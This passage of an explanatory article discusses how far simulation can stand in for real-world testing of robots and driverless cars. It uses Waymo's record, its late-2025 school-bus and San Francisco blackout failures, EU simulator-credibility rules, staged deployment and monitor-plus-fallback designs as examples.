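The method helps only if the simulator tends to be right about individual trials. When simulated and real success rates are similar, the correlation between paired results must be above 0.5 for their differences to vary less than the real scores alone. At 0.6, the variance is 20% lower, so the same precision requires about a fifth fewer real trials. At 0.3, the simple version of the method would do worse than ignoring the simulator.

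Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials to get an equally precise answer when they added simulated runs. They tested a policy trained for one task and a version of π₀, a general robot model from Physical Intelligence. They also describe a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help. The reduction is useful to a laboratory that spends weeks resetting tables. However, it is much smaller than the low price of a simulated run would suggest, because the paired trials limit the precision however many simulated runs there are.

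This limit matters most for rare failures. If 300 paired trials produce no failures, real or simulated, the correction is zero. The corrected estimate could then be one in a million, even though the 300 real trials don't rule out a failure rate close to 1%.

### When the real record contains simulations

Real driving data can depend on a simulator too. If a car's safety monitor brakes because a collision seems likely, and no collision follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. To find out, engineers have to work out what would have happened without it, usually by simulation. The same applies when a human safety driver takes over. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive, particularly if other drivers would have reacted.

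A 2020 report by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counted 47 collisions and other contacts over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, mostly with safety drivers. Only 18 had happened. The other 29 came from simulations of what the car would have done if the safety driver had not intervened. Counting them was more honest than leaving them out, but it made the record's accuracy depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved.

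Salako and Muhammad mainly study records that leave out detail. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one kind of driving and gets four wrong. Twice it intervenes for no reason, and twice it lets the car continue into danger. A log with only the total number of errors doesn't distinguish between these two kinds. They prove that an assessor who tries to be cautious with such a log can still end up more confident than the full record would justify.

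### Waymo's simulated and real miles

Waymo is the best case for comparing simulated and real-world records because it has a great deal of both. The company says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. In a 2021 study, its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo car in the place of each driver involved. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

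This is a sensible way to study events too rare to wait for. But all 72 crashes were caused by people, so the study could not include mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces matching camera and laser-sensor data, and engineers can change a scene by describing what they want. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant in the road. A learned simulator like this makes it much easier to add a situation to the list, which should reduce c. Somebody still has to think of each situation, and the model has to simulate it correctly. Its accuracy is hard to check for rare events, because recordings contain few examples of them.

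Waymo's cars have a strong safety record on real roads. The company's figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own calculation, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The comparison depends on how well the human figures match the roads and hours Waymo drives, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to the choice of benchmark alone.

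Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, but it leaves the cars' death rate largely uncertain. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving them, 127 million miles would rule out only death rates above about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

### School buses and dark traffic lights

Two of Waymo's failures in late 2025 show different ways in which a good record can mislead.

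American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases in the 2025–26 school year in which Waymo cars had driven past such buses. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. Nobody was hurt, but the district reported violations even after the company had updated its cars.

These encounters were foreseeable. School buses appear in every American driving manual, and any simulator of American streets could include them. Waymo has not published whether its simulated tests covered these particular encounters, so there are at least two possible explanations. The tests may have lacked some detail, such as a bus on the far side of a wide road, which would be a distribution gap. Or they may have included it and scored the car's behaviour as acceptable, which would be an objective gap. The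 problem barely affected the overall crash rate, because illegally passing a bus rarely ends in a crash. It still matters because the victim of such a crash is likely to be a child.

The other failure came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. According to Waymo, its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for staff to confirm what it had detected. With so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited.

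Waymo had prepared for a dark traffic light but not for thousands at once. The company has not said what its simulations included. A simulator that tests one car at a time would have missed the problem, however realistic its streets were, because a queue for help forms only when many cars share the same staff.

The power cut also violates the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help once every 100 hours. If the requests are independent, staff receive about ten an hour, which a small team can handle. But if one event causes half the cars to need help within ten minutes, the same team receives 500 requests in that time, even though the average over a year hardly changes.

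Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

The European Union sets out conditions for simulated evidence in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation, but they have to show that their simulator is credible. The rules, which follow guidelines developed at the United Nations, list five properties:

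- Capability: what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
- Accuracy: how closely its results match data from real tests.
- Correctness: whether its code and data are sound.
- Usability: what training its users need.
- Fitness for purpose: whether it suits this vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

A manufacturer therefore needs real tests before its simulated ones count. The UN guidelines also treat simulation as one part of an assessment that includes track tests, driving on public roads, an audit of the company's safety processes and monitoring after approval.

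These requirements are reasonable and would probably have caught the wall-sliding in Kadian and colleagues' simulator. They help less with c. A manufacturer can show that its simulator matches 500 real tests, but it chose those tests from situations it already knew about. Monitoring after approval is the only part of the assessment that can reveal situations it didn't know about.

The United States has no comparable federal approval for a driverless car's software. Manufacturers have long certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover little of how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. States add their own rules, and California requires permits for testing and for carrying passengers. A company therefore decides for itself how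 much to trust its simulator before its cars go on the road, and federal regulators mostly judge how the cars perform afterward.

### Putting a few cars on the road first

If simulation cannot show that a system is safe enough, and real testing would take decades, the remaining option is to start small. Testimony published by RAND (2018) as its author's personal opinion recommends regulation that gradually lets driverless cars drive more as they meet stricter safety criteria. Koopman and Wagner (2020) write in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that traditional safety engineering assumes the first unit sold is already safe enough. They would instead let a company launch when the expected level of safety is acceptable but still uncertain, provided the company can be relied on to learn from what happens and reduce the uncertainty quickly.

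*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports an argument by Bishop and colleagues that building up confidence in stages is inevitable. Their method, which Salako and Muhammad also describe, ties the amount of driving in each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance of completing it without a failure. The early stages are small because the estimate is low, and each stage completed without a failure justifies a larger one.

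Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that a company will complete a stage without a failure. For a company with a million clean miles and no other evidence, the chance of completing another 100,000 miles is 1/1.1, or 91%. If it succeeds, it can add another 10%, and so on. But the chance of getting from 1 million to 275 million miles without a failure is 1 in 275, whether the company does it in one stage or sixty. Using stages means that fewer cars are on the road when the first failure happens and somebody is ready to stop them, but it doesn't make a failure less likely.

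A company with better evidence at the start is more likely to succeed. A well-checked simulator is most useful at that point because it can find many of the faults before the first stage and justify a less pessimistic initial estimate of reliability.

Expanding a fleet in stages has weaknesses too. A problem that appears only at scale, such as the queue in San Francisco, stays hidden while the fleet is small. Assessors also have to decide how many of the old miles still count after each software update. Counting all of them can mask a bad update, while counting none means the company starts again every few weeks. Assessors can count some of the miles when they have separate evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, but much of that evidence will come from simulation.

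### Monitoring and safe fallback

Monitoring works only if somebody notices the failures. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting them, so crash reports would not have revealed the problem. The Austin school district found it because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. If a warehouse robot damages one parcel in 1,000, there may be no similar recording.

Better simulators reduce c, the share of situations outside the simulator. A good fallback instead reduces f, the failure rate in those situations, and its designers don't need to identify them in advance. In the earlier example, cutting f from 20% to 1% would lower the real failure rate from one in 5,000 to about one in 100,000.

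In a common design for self-driving cars, one part of the software drives and a second checks its decisions. If a decision fails the check, a third part takes over and brings the car to a safe state, for instance by pulling over. Suppose the driving software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 trips and the checker misses one mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous mistake gets through once in a million trips.

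The driving software and its checker probably won't fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program, hoping one would catch another's mistakes. Reliability improved, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. If half the driving software's mistakes happen in thick fog, and the checker misses half of those, a dangerous mistake gets through about once in 40,000 trips. Testing the two parts separately in clear weather would not reveal this shared weakness.

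The fallback also needs a safe state. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, unless it is holding a patient. Pulling over is safe for one car on a quiet street. In San Francisco, the cars waited for confirmation as a precaution, but hundreds of them waiting at once could block the road for an ambulance. Driving more slowly from the start is a milder precaution that leaves more time to correct errors, and Aljalbout and colleagues list it among the ways to make robots less sensitive to a simulator's mistakes. It makes every trip slower, including the great majority on which nothing unexpected happens.
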